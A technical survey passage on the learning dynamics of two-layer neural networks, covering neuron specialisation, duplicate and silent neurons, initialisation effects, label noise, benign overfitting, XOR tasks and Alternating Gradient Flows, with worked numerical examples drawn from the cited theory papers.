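In one run, a student with five neurons and error-function activations learned from a teacher with two features. Two neurons aligned with the first feature and three with the second, and the output weights in each group added up to roughly the teacher's output weight for that feature. Each group averages several noisy estimates of the same feature, so part of the noise cancels. Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution. For a single feature and K neurons, its error is proportional to 1/K. Large students sometimes did not reach this solution and stayed for a long time on a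 plateau with their neurons unevenly divided among the features.

Lack of specialisation cannot be the whole reason that ReLU and linear networks gain nothing from extra neurons. Goldt and colleagues suggest that these networks don't benefit because, without specialising, they have no separate estimates to average. But when they fixed every output weight of a linear student at 1/K, the final error fell as K grew, because small output weights act like a smaller learning rate. This student also had a lower final error than one with both layers trained. Its final weights were a resting point for training both layers too, but SGD never reached them from small random weights.

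### Duplicates with a fixed output layer

A network with fixed output weights can also form duplicates if those weights are small enough. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, studied error-function students whose output weights are M/K times the teacher's. In the 1995 setting, with every output weight at 1, the spare weight vectors decayed to zero. With the smaller weights, four neurons learning two features split into two pairs, as in the second column of the first table.

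The error function never exceeds 1, so a neuron with an output weight of 0.5 can supply at most half of a feature's maximum contribution. The network therefore needs both neurons in each pair.

Duplicate neurons converge slowly because some of their errors barely affect the output. If one neuron in a pair shifts towards the other feature and its partner shifts equally far away, their effects on the output cancel to first order. The gradient therefore barely corrects these shifts, which shrink only as 1/√t, where t is training time, and the error falls as 1/t² instead of exponentially. The plateau before specialisation also lasts K times as long at a given learning rate, though raising the learning rate in proportion to K removes the difference. With noisy labels, the final error for two, four and six neurons fell roughly as 1/K, much as Goldt and colleagues found when they trained both layers.

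### A race between two neurons

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, argue that specialisation depends more on the initial weights than on the activation function. With carefully chosen initial weights, they trained a ReLU student in which a few active neurons each matched a feature, and an error-function student whose neurons overlapped with many features. Goldt and colleagues had found the opposite pattern.

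The disagreement is partly about what "specialised" means. Jarvis and colleagues call a network specialised only if one neuron accounts for a feature while the others stay inactive, so they count neurons that share a feature as unspecialised. Goldt and colleagues count such neurons as specialised, since each still points along a single feature.

To explain how the initial weights act, Jarvis and colleagues analyse a linear network with two hidden neurons and a target with one feature of strength s. Each neuron, with its incoming and outgoing weights, forms a pathway from input to output. Once the weight vector w_i lines up with the feature, the pathway contributes ω_i = a_i|w_i|. Both pathways learn from the same residual:

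da_i/dt = |w_i|(s − ω_1 − ω_2),
d|w_i|/dt = a_i(s − ω_1 − ω_2).

Multiplying the first equation by a_i and the second by |w_i| makes their right-hand sides equal. The squares a_i² and |w_i|² therefore grow at the same rate, and their difference, the imbalance

λ_i = a_i² − |w_i|²,

keeps its initial value throughout training. The contribution of the pathway then grows at the rate

dω_i/dt = √(λ_i² + 4ω_i²) · (s − ω_1 − ω_2).

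When ω_i is tiny, the square root is close to the size of λ_i. A pathway with a large imbalance starts growing at once, while a balanced one has to grow exponentially from its small initial value.

Jarvis and colleagues define a pathway's escaping time as the moment its contribution first passes a small threshold, and its hitting time as the moment its contribution comes within that threshold of its final value. If the fast pathway hits before the slow one escapes, the slow one's contribution stays near zero. The slow pathway also falls further behind over time, because the fast one reduces the residual that drives learning in both.

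For example, let s = 1 and let the slow pathway start balanced with a contribution of 0.001. The fast pathway starts with no incoming weights, only an output weight. Solving the equations gives these final contributions:

| Initial output weight of the fast pathway | Its imbalance | Fast pathway | Slow pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

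All three networks compute the same function, but the second neuron is practically silent only in the first. Increasing the slow pathway's imbalance has the opposite effect, so the outcome depends on how the two compare.

ReLU neurons conserve the same imbalance under gradient flow, because scaling their weight vectors scales their output. Error-function neurons do not conserve it, so the linear theory is only a guide for them. Jarvis and colleagues therefore solved the overlap equations for two nonlinear neurons learning one feature. They set the initial output weights to r cos θ and r sin θ, so that r controls their overall size and θ their asymmetry. One neuron has zero output weight at θ = 0, and both have the same output weight at θ = 45°. With both activation functions, the asymmetry between the output weights affected the outcome most, but the scale of the weights in both layers also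 mattered.

Jarvis and colleagues found a similar effect in a deeper network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Making the encoder's early weights smaller and its last layer's weights larger improved the score for how well each number tracked a single property of the image, and hardly changed the reconstruction error. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

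### Forgetting

Whether a network's spare neurons are silent or duplicate others does not affect its error on the task it has just learned, but it matters when the network is then trained on another task. Jarvis and colleagues trained students on one teacher and then on a second, varying how similar the second teacher's weight vectors were to the first's. Each student used the same hidden neurons for both tasks but had separate output weights for each. Forgetting is the rise in error on the first task after training on the second.

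When the network has a silent spare neuron, forgetting can be worst if the two tasks are moderately similar. If the tasks are very different, the spare neuron learns the second task and the first neuron keeps its weights. If they are nearly identical, reusing the first neuron does little harm to performance on the first task. If they are moderately similar, training reuses the first neuron and turns it away from its original feature.

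Duplicate neurons leave no spare capacity, so training on the second task changes both. Forgetting then decreases steadily as the tasks become more similar. The same pattern occurs in a student with a silent spare neuron if its output weights for the second task start large and asymmetric, because such weights favour reuse of the already active neuron. An experiment with handwritten digits gave qualitatively similar results.

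The difference also affects elastic weight consolidation, a common method for reducing forgetting. It estimates how important each weight is to the first task and penalises changes to the important ones. With a silent spare, penalties of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ protected the first task and left the spare free to learn the second. Duplicates are equally important, so the method has no basis for protecting one over another. A penalty of 1 prevented the student from learning the second task, while 10⁻⁶ let it forget the first.

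### Which ReLU neurons grow large

A neuron can also gain a lead from its initial direction. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) analyses ReLU networks trained from small initial weights to sort inputs into two classes. Early in training, each neuron turns towards a target direction, which is the sum of the examples from one class that activate it minus the sum of those from the other. Neurons that start in similar directions are active on similar examples, so they turn towards the same target.

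Here, a neuron's size is the product of the lengths of its input and output weight vectors. Before the loss drops, this size grows exponentially at a rate proportional to cos δ, where δ is the neuron's angle to its target direction. If two neurons stayed at 20 and 60 degrees, the first would grow 1,000-fold in the time the second grew about 40-fold. Once the fastest-growing neurons reduce the error, the gradient shrinks for the whole group, so the others stay small.

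Pinson uses this to explain "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that perform about as well as the full network when trained alone from their initial weights. To find them, researchers usually train the full network and remove its smallest weights. On this account, the neurons that remain are those that began close to a useful direction.

Pinson tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images with a network of 250 neurons. With small initial weights and 200 training images, many neurons ended up pointing the same way. Merging those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 left 150 neurons and increased the loss by only 0.1%. With larger initial weights, merging neurons damaged the network, whether it was trained on 200 or 2,000 images. Alignment early in training still predicted which neurons would become large, though less clearly. The prediction can't be perfect, because target directions change once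 the loss falls, and some groups of neurons learn later than others.

### What an exact fit requires

Tian (2020), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, analyses the end of training instead. If a two-layer ReLU student has more neurons than its teacher, and the gradient is zero on every training example separately, then under mild conditions at least one student neuron lies exactly along each feature. Any student neuron that matches no feature either has zero output weight or cancels out with others on the same line.

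The proof uses the kink in the ReLU, the boundary in input space where a neuron switches on. No combination of ReLUs with kinks elsewhere can reproduce a given kink. So if the student's output equals the teacher's throughout a region of inputs, each teacher kink in that region must coincide with a student kink. The theorem requires that the data cover the kinks and that a student neuron be active around them.

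This rules out sharing as an exact solution for ReLU networks, but it allows silent spare neurons and duplicates. It also helps interpret Goldt and colleagues' ReLU results. The neurons in their student networks did not match features one to one, but without label noise, an exact fit would still place every contributing neuron on a feature's line, except those in groups that cancel out. Several neurons could then jointly represent one feature, contributing in any proportion.

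Tian proves an approximate version for small gradients and finite datasets, using slightly shifted copies of each example. For deeper networks, the result covers only the lowest layer, and the number of examples it requires can grow exponentially with depth. It assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is small on every example, but does not show that gradient descent reaches this point. The plateau saddle does not satisfy this assumption. In Tian's experiments, students with as many neurons as the teacher got stuck despite long training, while wider ones matched more of the features. Neurons that matched no feature ended up with small output weights.

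### Activation, output weights and initial weights

The activation function and the output layer together determine which exact solutions exist. With the error function and output weights of 1, a network with zero error cannot contain working duplicates, whatever its initial weights. Richert and colleagues showed that reducing the fixed output weights makes duplicates possible and even necessary, so duplicates do not require a trained output layer. Training the output layer allows either silent spares or duplicates to develop.

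When several exact solutions exist, the initial weights determine which one the network learns. Jarvis and colleagues provide convincing evidence of this for one feature and two neurons, with both layers trained. Their evidence does not show that initial weights matter more than the activation function in general, because their comparison leaves out networks with fixed output layers, where the activation function can rule out an outcome. ReLU networks are especially sensitive to initial weights because any division of a feature between neurons fits equally well.

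### One neuron for many features

A student with too few neurons cannot reproduce the target, and its best approximation may copy some features or average several. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) begin with a one-neuron student and a target with k perpendicular features of equal strength. They prove that when the activation is the error function, the best neuron points along the average of the features, with squared length 1/(2k − 1) and output weight k.

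These are the overlaps at Saad and Solla's symmetric fixed point, because k identical neurons with output weight 1 compute the same function as one neuron with output weight k. So on the plateau, a network with k neurons does exactly as well as the best single neuron.

With more neurons, the student can divide the features into groups and assign one neuron to each. Şimşek and colleagues prove that every such arrangement is a stationary point for the error function, provided that each neuron is the best single approximation to its group. Neurons in different groups are perpendicular, and because the error function is odd, the products of their outputs average to zero. For two neurons and four features, the possibilities include:

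| Arrangement | Generalisation error |
|---|---|
| Each neuron copies one feature, and two features have no neuron | 0.333 |
| Each neuron averages two features | 0.0232 |
| One neuron copies a feature, and the other averages three | 0.0203 |

Leaving features out is by far the worst choice, because a neuron that averages a group of features captures the linear part of each one, which is most of the feature. Unequal groups give a lower error than equal ones because the second feature in a group adds 0.0116 to the error, the third adds 0.0087, and each later one adds close to 0.0075. The best of these arrangements has every neuron but one copy a single feature, while the remaining neuron averages the other features.

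### Copying with small leans

Gradient descent can also reach a different kind of solution. In *On-Line Learning of Unrealizable Tasks*, Scarpetta and Saad trained three neurons on four features with all output weights fixed at 1. After the usual plateau, each neuron copied a different feature and kept a small overlap with the remaining feature.

These leans supply the linear part of the missing feature, as similar leans do for the backward ReLU neurons described earlier. Scarpetta and Saad find that the remaining error in large networks is proportional to the number of missing neurons, at

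(π − 3)/(6π) ≈ 0.0075

for each. This equals the nonlinear part of one feature's contribution, which the leans cannot reproduce.

With one neuron missing, copying with leans therefore gives a loss of about 0.0075 in a large network, compared with 0.0116 when one neuron averages two features. In a small network, the leans have to be larger and distort the copies more, so averaging can give a lower loss.

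In simulations, Şimşek and colleagues trained both layers of student networks with error-function activations, using 20 random starts for each network size, and found that the outcome depended on the ratio of neurons to features.

| Neurons per feature | Where training ended | Solution with the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | Always one averaging neuron, the rest copying | One averaging neuron |
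| 0.46 to 0.6 | Either solution | One averaging neuron |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | Always copies with leans | One averaging neuron |
| Above about 0.75 | Always copies with leans | Copies with leans |

Between 0.6 and 0.75, gradient flow consistently failed to reach the better solution. These thresholds come from simulations, and Şimşek and colleagues only conjecture that having one averaging neuron is the best possible arrangement when there are few neurons. Student networks with ReLU activations reached similar arrangements, with slightly different overlaps.

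This shortage of neurons is related to the superposition that Elhage and colleagues studied. Şimşek and colleagues propose using the results to compress a large network into a smaller one. For mild compression, they suggest starting each neuron in the small network as a copy of a different neuron in the large one. For strong compression, they suggest starting one neuron as an average of all the large network's neurons that weren't copied. They leave open whether this works when the features overlap or differ in strength.

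## Noise in labels, inputs and finite training sets

Most of the results so far assume exact labels and an endless supply of examples. In real data, some labels are wrong and inputs contain parts unrelated to the label. Every finite dataset also contains accidental patterns, such as a patch of background that occurs in only one training image, which a network can memorise instead of learning the features. Online SGD rules out memorisation, so researchers can use it to study label noise on its own.

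### Label noise in online SGD

Saad and Solla, in *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks* (1996), add noise to their overlap equations for m neurons and m perpendicular features, again with the error function as the activation function and output weights of 1. They compare output noise, a Gaussian number of variance σ² added to the teacher's output, with model noise, a separate Gaussian number of variance σ² added to v_n · x in each teacher neuron before the activation function. In both cases they measure the error against the noiseless teacher.

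Output noise changes only the equation for Q, which gains a term proportional to η²σ². Like the η² term already there, this term comes from the finite step size. It makes the weight vectors longer, which raises the error both on the plateau and after it.

A little output noise shortens the plateau. When ησ² is small, a neuron's extra overlap with its own feature grows faster than it would without noise, and the increase in growth rate is proportional to ησ². Saad and Solla found in their numerical solutions that the trend reverses with more noise, and the neurons stay alike for longer. Random fluctuations cannot explain the earlier separation at low noise, because the overlap equations are deterministic and every neuron receives the same noisy label.

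Once the neurons have specialised, the error settles at

ε = (√3/6π) ησ²m,

which is Goldt and colleagues' formula with no spare neurons. For three neurons, η = 0.2 and σ² = 0.3, that is 0.017, not far below the 0.020 of the noiseless plateau. Because this error is proportional to η, a learning rate that decays to zero removes it. Decaying from the start would be a mistake, since the plateau lasts in proportion to 1/η. Saad and Solla therefore hold η constant until the neurons begin to separate, and then divide it by t^z, where t is the time since that moment. The power z cannot exceed 1, or the steps shrink so quickly that the weights stop short of the solution. In their runs with three neurons, z = 1/2 made the error fall fastest, though they have no proof that it is the best choice.

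Model noise leaves the length of the plateau unchanged, and the final error is

ε = (√3/12π) σ²m + (a term proportional to ησ²).

The first part does not contain η, so no decay schedule removes it. It arises because noise inside a nonlinear unit changes the average label. With the error function as the activation, averaging over the noise gives exactly the output of a neuron with the shorter weight vector v_n/√(1 + σ²). A student that learns slowly enough to average over the noise converges to these shorter vectors. Output noise averages to zero, so it does not change the target.

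This argument supports Saad and Solla's conclusion that some error remains, but not their estimate of its size. With three neurons and σ² = 0.1, the shortened vectors give an error of about 0.0004, while the first part of the formula gives 0.014.

Weight decay can prevent specialisation. At every step it subtracts (κ/d) w_i from each weight vector, where κ is its strength, which shrinks a neuron's lead along with the rest of the vector. It also keeps the vectors short, so the neurons stay in the range where the error function is nearly linear and the force that separates them is weaker. As κ increases, the growth rate of the lead falls steadily to zero at a threshold proportional to η. Above this threshold the plateau is stable, and the network never leaves it. For two neurons and a small learning rate, the equations give a threshold of κ ≈ 0.05η.

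Saad and Solla found no case in which weight decay improved the result or sped up training, whether the labels were noisy or the network had spare neurons. They think this is typical of online learning, where there is no fixed training set to overfit.

### Signal against noise in a fixed dataset

Training on a fixed dataset gives a neuron another way to lower the loss, which is to align with the noise in individual examples. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, work out when it does so. Each of their inputs consists of two patches, like two pieces of an image. One patch is yμ, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and μ is a fixed signal vector, the only feature in the problem. The other patch is a random noise vector ξ, perpendicular to μ, whose d entries have standard deviation σ_p. Its length is about σ_p√d, so the signal-to-noise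 ratio is

SNR = |μ|/(σ_p√d).

The network has m neurons with output weight 1/m and another m with output weight −1/m. Each neuron applies its weight vector to both patches and adds the two responses. The activation function is σ(z) = ReLU(z)^q with q > 2. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), which approaches zero as the output f grows in the direction of the correct label y.

Every gradient step adds multiples of μ and of the n training noise vectors to a neuron's weights. The weight vector therefore always has the form

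w = w(0) ± γ μ/|μ|² + Σ_i ρ_i ξ_i/|ξ_i|²,

with a plus sign if the neuron's output weight is positive. Cao and colleagues call this the signal-noise decomposition. The coefficient γ tracks how far the neuron has learned the feature, and ρ_i tracks how far it has memorised the noise in example i. All of the memorised noise lies in the neuron's orthogonal component.

One step of gradient descent changes the coefficients as follows:

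γ increases by (η/nm) Σ_i g_i σ′(w · y_i μ) |μ|²,
ρ_i increases by (η/nm) g_i σ′(w · ξ_i) |ξ_i|².

g_i lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much example i still contributes to the gradient. The second line applies to examples whose label has the same sign as the neuron's output weight. For the others, ρ_i becomes slightly negative and has little effect.

At the start the outputs are close to zero, so g_i is about ½ for every example and does not affect the comparison. The signal has the advantage of numbers, because it occurs in all n examples and each noise vector occurs in only one. The noise has the advantage of length whenever SNR is below 1. Longer vectors receive larger updates, and they also have larger overlaps with the random initial weights. Since σ′(z) = q z^(q−1) for positive z, each overlap grows in proportion to its own (q−1)-th power, just as the overlaps with different features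 did under a target of degree q. If the initial weights have standard deviation σ_0, the times to reach an overlap of order 1 are, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

- m / (η σ_0^(q−2) |μ|^q) for the signal;
- n m / (η σ_0^(q−2) |ξ|^q) for the noise.

The ratio of the noise time to the signal time is n · SNR^q. If this ratio is well above 1, the neurons learn the signal first. The network then classifies the training examples correctly, every g_i falls towards zero, and the noise coefficients stop growing while they are still tiny. If it is well below 1, the neurons learn the noise first, and the signal coefficients stop growing while they are still tiny.

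Here is one case on each side for q = 3 and 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

| | Strong signal | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| n · SNR³ | 8 | 0.125 |
| First overlap to reach order 1 | with the signal | with the training noise |
| Growth of the other overlap by then | about 14% | about 14% |
| Final training loss | near zero | near zero |
| Final test loss | near zero | stays large |

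The two networks look the same on the training data, but a fourfold difference in SNR determines whether they have learned anything that generalises to new inputs.

Cao and colleagues prove this pattern on both sides of the boundary, leaving a narrow gap between the two regimes. Their theorem requires a very large input dimension, at least about m⁴n⁴ for q = 3, which keeps the noise vectors in different examples almost perpendicular.

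They call the good case benign overfitting, the usual term for when a network fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well. The name is slightly misleading here because there is little overfitting in the good case. The labels are all correct, and the neurons memorise hardly any noise. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) treats the harder case, with plain ReLU and some flipped training labels that the network can fit only by memorising. It also finds a sharp boundary between the good and bad cases, and on the good side the test error is close to the share of flipped labels.

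### The activation power moves the boundary

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare the boundaries for different activation functions in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* The table's last column gives the SNR at the boundary for 1,000 examples, again ignoring constants.

| Activation | Quantity of order 1 at the boundary | SNR at the boundary |
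|---|---|---|
| ReLU⁴ | n · SNR⁴ | 0.18 |
| ReLU³ | n · SNR³ | 0.10 |
| ReLU² | n · SNR² | 0.03 |
| ReLU | n · d · SNR⁴ | 0.006 for d = 1,000,000 |

Higher powers need a stronger signal because they amplify any initial advantage, and in this range of SNR the noise has that advantage. The same amplification that makes a neuron specialise on one feature under a high-degree target can make it specialise on the noise in a single example.

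The slope of plain ReLU, by contrast, does not depend on the size of the overlap, so the neurons learn the signal and memorise the noise in a roughly fixed proportion. The test error then depends on whether, for a new input, the response to the signal outweighs the random response of the memorised vectors. That random response shrinks as the dimension d grows, which is why d appears in the condition.

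Deliberately adding label noise can make gradient descent learn the signal below the boundary. Huang, Han and colleagues flip each training label with a small probability, drawing new flips at every step. They prove that, with squared ReLU and a weak signal, ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss close to zero but leaves a test error of at least 24%. With random flips, the training loss never becomes small, but the test error falls close to zero when d is much larger than n².

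The proposed explanation is that each noise coefficient ρ_i depends on the label of a single example. When that label flips, the coefficient moves back, and it does so by more if the network has memorised the example more confidently. The signal coefficient sums contributions from all the examples, so a small share of flips barely slows its growth. In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% label flips, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while the test accuracy kept rising.

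The training objective also affects whether a network learns signal or noise. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, use the activation z² and confirm that a classifier switches sharply between learning signal and learning noise near a constant value of n · SNR². They then train a similar network to remove added noise from its inputs, as image generators do. That network learns both signal and noise, in a ratio proportional to n · SNR². A denoiser has to reproduce the whole input, so telling the classes apart is not enough to minimise its loss.

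### Features learned early and lost late

Cao and colleagues' networks keep whatever they learn first, but in other settings a network learns the feature and later loses it. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies gradient flow on a fixed dataset with noisy labels and a target that depends on one direction. Both layers train, and the weight vectors keep length 1. The number of examples is proportional to the number of weights.

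In Montanari and Urbani's time units, the neurons find the feature within a time that does not depend on the number of neurons m. The training and test errors fall together during this stage. The test error then stays roughly constant for a long stretch while the output weights slowly grow. At times of order m, these weights are large enough for the network to fit the label noise. The training error goes to zero, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method, which means the network no longer uses the feature. A wider network therefore starts to overfit later, although it has more capacity to do so. The calculation uses a technique from statistical physics and replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Montanari and Urbani find that it describes actual networks well, and they prove two simpler results that agree with it.

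### The XOR task

When the data have a single signal vector, a neuron can learn only that feature or the noise. To study noise and specialisation together, theorists use the XOR task, the simplest classification problem in which different neurons have to learn different features. The inputs form four clusters centred at ±μ_1 and ±μ_2, where μ_1 and μ_2 are perpendicular and equally long. The clusters at ±μ_1 have the label +1, and those at ±μ_2 have the label −1.

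A linear classifier can do no better than guess, because it gives opposite answers at opposite points, and opposite clusters share a label. Four ReLU neurons are enough:

|μ_1 · x| − |μ_2 · x| = ReLU(μ_1 · x) + ReLU(−μ_1 · x) − ReLU(μ_2 · x) − ReLU(−μ_2 · x).

In a specialised network, each neuron with a positive output weight points to one of the clusters at ±μ_1, and each neuron with a negative output weight points to one of those at ±μ_2.

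*Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient descent finds this arrangement even if an adversary corrupts a small constant fraction of the training labels. The result assumes that the cluster centres have length 1, the noise around them is shorter, and the output weights stay fixed. The proof divides a neuron's training into two stages.

At the start, the cosine of the angle between a typical neuron's weights and a cluster centre is only about 1/√d. Noise within a cluster shifts the neuron's input by a similar amount, so the neuron responds to slightly more than half of the examples in the cluster its weights point slightly towards, and to slightly less than half of those in the opposite cluster. That difference is still a fixed fraction of the dataset. The first gradient step adds up the examples to which the neuron responds, each multiplied by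 its label. Corrupted labels reduce the surplus from the favoured cluster but are too few to cancel it. Since the initial weights are tiny and the step is large, the sum replaces them, and the cosine rises from order 1/√d to order 1.

After that, the neuron responds to every example in its own cluster and to none in the opposite one, and it keeps growing towards its cluster centre. The proof must also show that the neuron's overlap with the other class's centres stays small. A positive neuron pointing along μ_1 + 100μ_2 would respond correctly to both clusters at ±μ_1, but far more strongly to the cluster at μ_2, which belongs to the other class.

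Training stops after a constant number of steps. By then the network gives the true label for every training example, including those with corrupted labels, and its test error exceeds the share of corrupted labels by at most about 1/√n.

The theorem includes early stopping, and Frei and colleagues tested what happens without it. They flipped 15% of the labels and trained a network of 400 neurons until it fitted the flipped labels too. Test accuracy fell when examples far outnumbered dimensions, but stayed at the optimal 85% when dimensions far outnumbered examples.

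### Fitting the wrong labels first

A network can also fit noisy labels before it learns to generalise. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the same task with much weaker signals and a dimension above n² times the squared length of the centres. After one step of gradient descent, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but its accuracy on new data is close to 50%. Later it classifies almost all new inputs correctly while still fitting the flipped labels. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

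The first step produces a linear classifier. Each neuron's weights become a sum of the examples to which it responded, multiplied by their labels and by the neuron's output weight. The random selections average out over many neurons. Positive and negative neurons respond on opposite sides, and because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the whole network computes roughly

(Σ_i y_i x_i) · x

times a constant. For a training input x_k, this sum contains y_k|x_k|². In such a high dimension that term outweighs all the others, because different examples are nearly perpendicular. Every training example therefore receives its own label, right or wrong. On new inputs the linear classifier is useless, as any linear classifier is for XOR.

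Over the following steps, the neurons specialise as positive neurons that started with a slight preference for the cluster at μ_1 gain overlap with it at a steady rate. The negative neurons' overlaps with μ_1 grow at a rate smaller by a factor of order √(log n / n). The useful directions soon dominate the output on new data, while the memorised noise still determines the output on the flipped examples.

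Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and that of Frei and colleagues to the signal-to-noise ratio. When the noise is small relative to the signal, examples from the same cluster are nearly identical, and a few steps of training cannot separate the mislabelled ones from the rest. Large noise gives each example a direction that it barely shares with the others, so the network can fit a wrong label with little effect on its output for other examples.

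The delay in the theorem is very short. Good accuracy begins after about n^0.01 steps, up to a constant factor, and the proof covers only the first √n steps. In the experiments, smaller learning rates delayed both overfitting and generalisation. The theorem does show that a network can fit noisy training labels perfectly with either no specialisation or a great deal of it.

### XOR without a gap between the classes

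Both of these results rely on empty space between the clusters. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, study data without this gap. Their inputs are Gaussian in every direction, and the label is the sign of −x_1x_2, which puts many inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. They train both layers together with fresh batches of examples. The useful directions are the two diagonals of the (x_1, x_2) plane.

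While the outputs are small, the neurons hardly interact. Each neuron's component along the diagonal that matches the sign of its output weight grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step, while its component along the other diagonal stays small. Later the neurons grow at different rates and are hard to track individually, so Braun and Imaizumi group them into four blocks, one for each direction along the two diagonals, and prove that the blocks stay almost equal in average size. This average size, N, grows at a constant relative rate at first. The rate then falls as 1/N³ because only inputs near the boundary still contribute to the gradient, so N grows as the cube root of time.

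The guarantee on the average loss is weak because the bound shrinks like 1/√(log log d), which is about 0.6 for a million dimensions before any constant factor. A second guarantee is more informative, because it shows that the trained network almost certainly classifies correctly any input that lies more than a fixed distance from the boundary.

Label noise does more damage here than in the clustered version, because no gap separates the classes. In Braun and Imaizumi's simulations, flipping only 5% of the labels noticeably lowered test performance, although it shifted the learned boundary only slightly. Even a slight shift leaves some inputs between the true boundary and the learned one, where the network misclassifies them. In the clustered version, a slight shift stays within the gap and causes no errors.

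### Inputs with many noisy copies of a few variables

Extra input dimensions carry only noise in all these models, but in real data they often carry further measurements of the same thing. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) models this with N hidden variables s_1, …, s_N, each +1 or −1. The d inputs fall into N groups, and every input in group i is a noisy copy of s_i. The label is some function of the hidden variables, and N stays fixed while d grows.

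Suppose each copy has the wrong sign 20% of the time. One copy gives little information about s_i, but the average over 100 copies is 0.6 s_i with a standard deviation of only 0.08, so its sign is almost never wrong. More dimensions now make the task easier, provided the network learns which inputs are copies of the same s_i.

Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that gradient descent can learn labels that depend on hidden variables with a number of examples that grows only as a power of log d. By comparison, learning the product of three independent input signs, which has leap 3, was conjectured to require about d² examples. In their proof, they train the first layer for a single step and then train the output layer. The first step moves each neuron to a random combination of the groups' mean directions. A neuron's input then depends almost entirely on the hidden variables, and random initialisation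 makes it very likely that each combination of their values gives a different number. The output layer only has to assign the right label to each number.

Each of these neurons responds to a mixture of all the groups rather than specialising on one, and the network still predicts well. However, the required width grows like 2^N, so the method suits only a handful of hidden variables. The theorem also uses a polynomial activation of degree at least 2^N.

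Experiments with ordinary SGD on both layers agree with the prediction. Cornacchia and Massoulié trained 1,000 ReLU neurons on the product of three hidden variables, with 20% of the copies flipped. Once d was large enough, the number of examples needed to reach a test loss of 0.05 stayed roughly constant. They also trained a network with 128 hidden neurons to identify three types of blood cell from the activity of their genes, many of which rise and fall together. The learning curves for 200 or more genes nearly coincided, though this is only a mild test because the three cell types are easy to tell apart.

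The theorem requires every group to carry at least a fixed share of the total signal. A hidden variable with only a few faint copies could leave too small a trace in the first gradient step for the output layer to use.

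## Features of unequal strength: which are learned first and which are left out

Most of the targets so far give every feature the same weight. In real data, some features explain far more of the labels than others, and a network that starts from small weights tends to learn them one at a time. The loss then falls in steps, with a plateau before each. The network may never learn the weakest features, because some loss functions stop producing a useful gradient before the network learns them.

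### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues describe the staircase with Alternating Gradient Flows, an algorithm that approximates gradient flow from small initial weights. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are so small that they contribute almost nothing to the output, and active ones, whose weights are of ordinary size. All neurons start dormant, and the algorithm then alternates between two steps.

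In the first step only the dormant neurons move. Each one separately increases its utility,

U_i = E[f_i(x) r(x)], with r(x) = y(x) − f_active(x),

where f_i is the neuron's own output and f_active is the combined output of the active neurons. The utility is the neuron's share of the correlation term (with the sign reversed), except that the residual r replaces the target. Dormant neurons don't change the residual, so they don't affect one another.

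Let θ_i be the vector of all the neuron's weights, incoming and outgoing. Near zero, the utility is proportional to the κ-th power of this vector's length. The degree κ is 2 for a linear or ReLU neuron and 3 for a neuron that squares its input. The direction of θ_i then changes at a speed proportional to |θ_i|^(κ−2), and its length at the rate

d|θ_i|/dt = κ |θ_i|^(κ−1) Ū_i,

where Ū_i is the utility the neuron would have at length 1. The length's rate has one more factor of |θ_i|. With κ = 2 and a length of 0.001, the direction changes at a speed of order 1 and the length at a speed of order 0.001. The neuron can therefore turn a long way while its output stays negligible, as on Kumar's plateau.

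To find out which neuron becomes active first, the algorithm keeps a running total for each one, the accumulated utility S_i, which is the integral of κŪ_i over time. A neuron becomes active when its length reaches 1. Solving the equation for the length shows that this happens when S_i reaches

- log(1/|θ_i(0)|) if κ = 2;
- 1/|θ_i(0)| − 1 if κ = 3.

In the second step, the algorithm minimises the loss over all the active neurons, including the new one, while the dormant neurons keep the lengths and directions they have already reached. It treats this step as instantaneous because it is short compared with the time a dormant neuron takes to grow. The loss drops suddenly, leaving a new residual that gives the remaining dormant neurons new utilities. An active neuron can become dormant again if the minimisation returns its weights to zero.

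### An example with two features

Take a network with two linear neurons, each of which receives only one input:

f(x) = a_1 w_1 x_1 + a_2 w_2 x_2.

The target is y = 2x_1 + x_2, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Each neuron starts with a_i = w_i and length 0.001, so the threshold for the accumulated utility is log 1000, or 6.9.

While both neurons are dormant, the residual equals the target. Its correlation is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 with x_1 and 1 + 1 = 2 with x_2. The two accumulated utilities grow at these rates.

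| | Before the first jump | Between the jumps | After the second jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.6 | from 4.6 |
| Network output | 0 | 2.5x_1 | 2x_1 + x_2 |
| Growth rate of S_2 | 2.0 | 0.75 | none |
| S_2 at the end of the stage | 5.5 | 6.9 | none |
| Loss | 3.5 | 0.375 | 0 |

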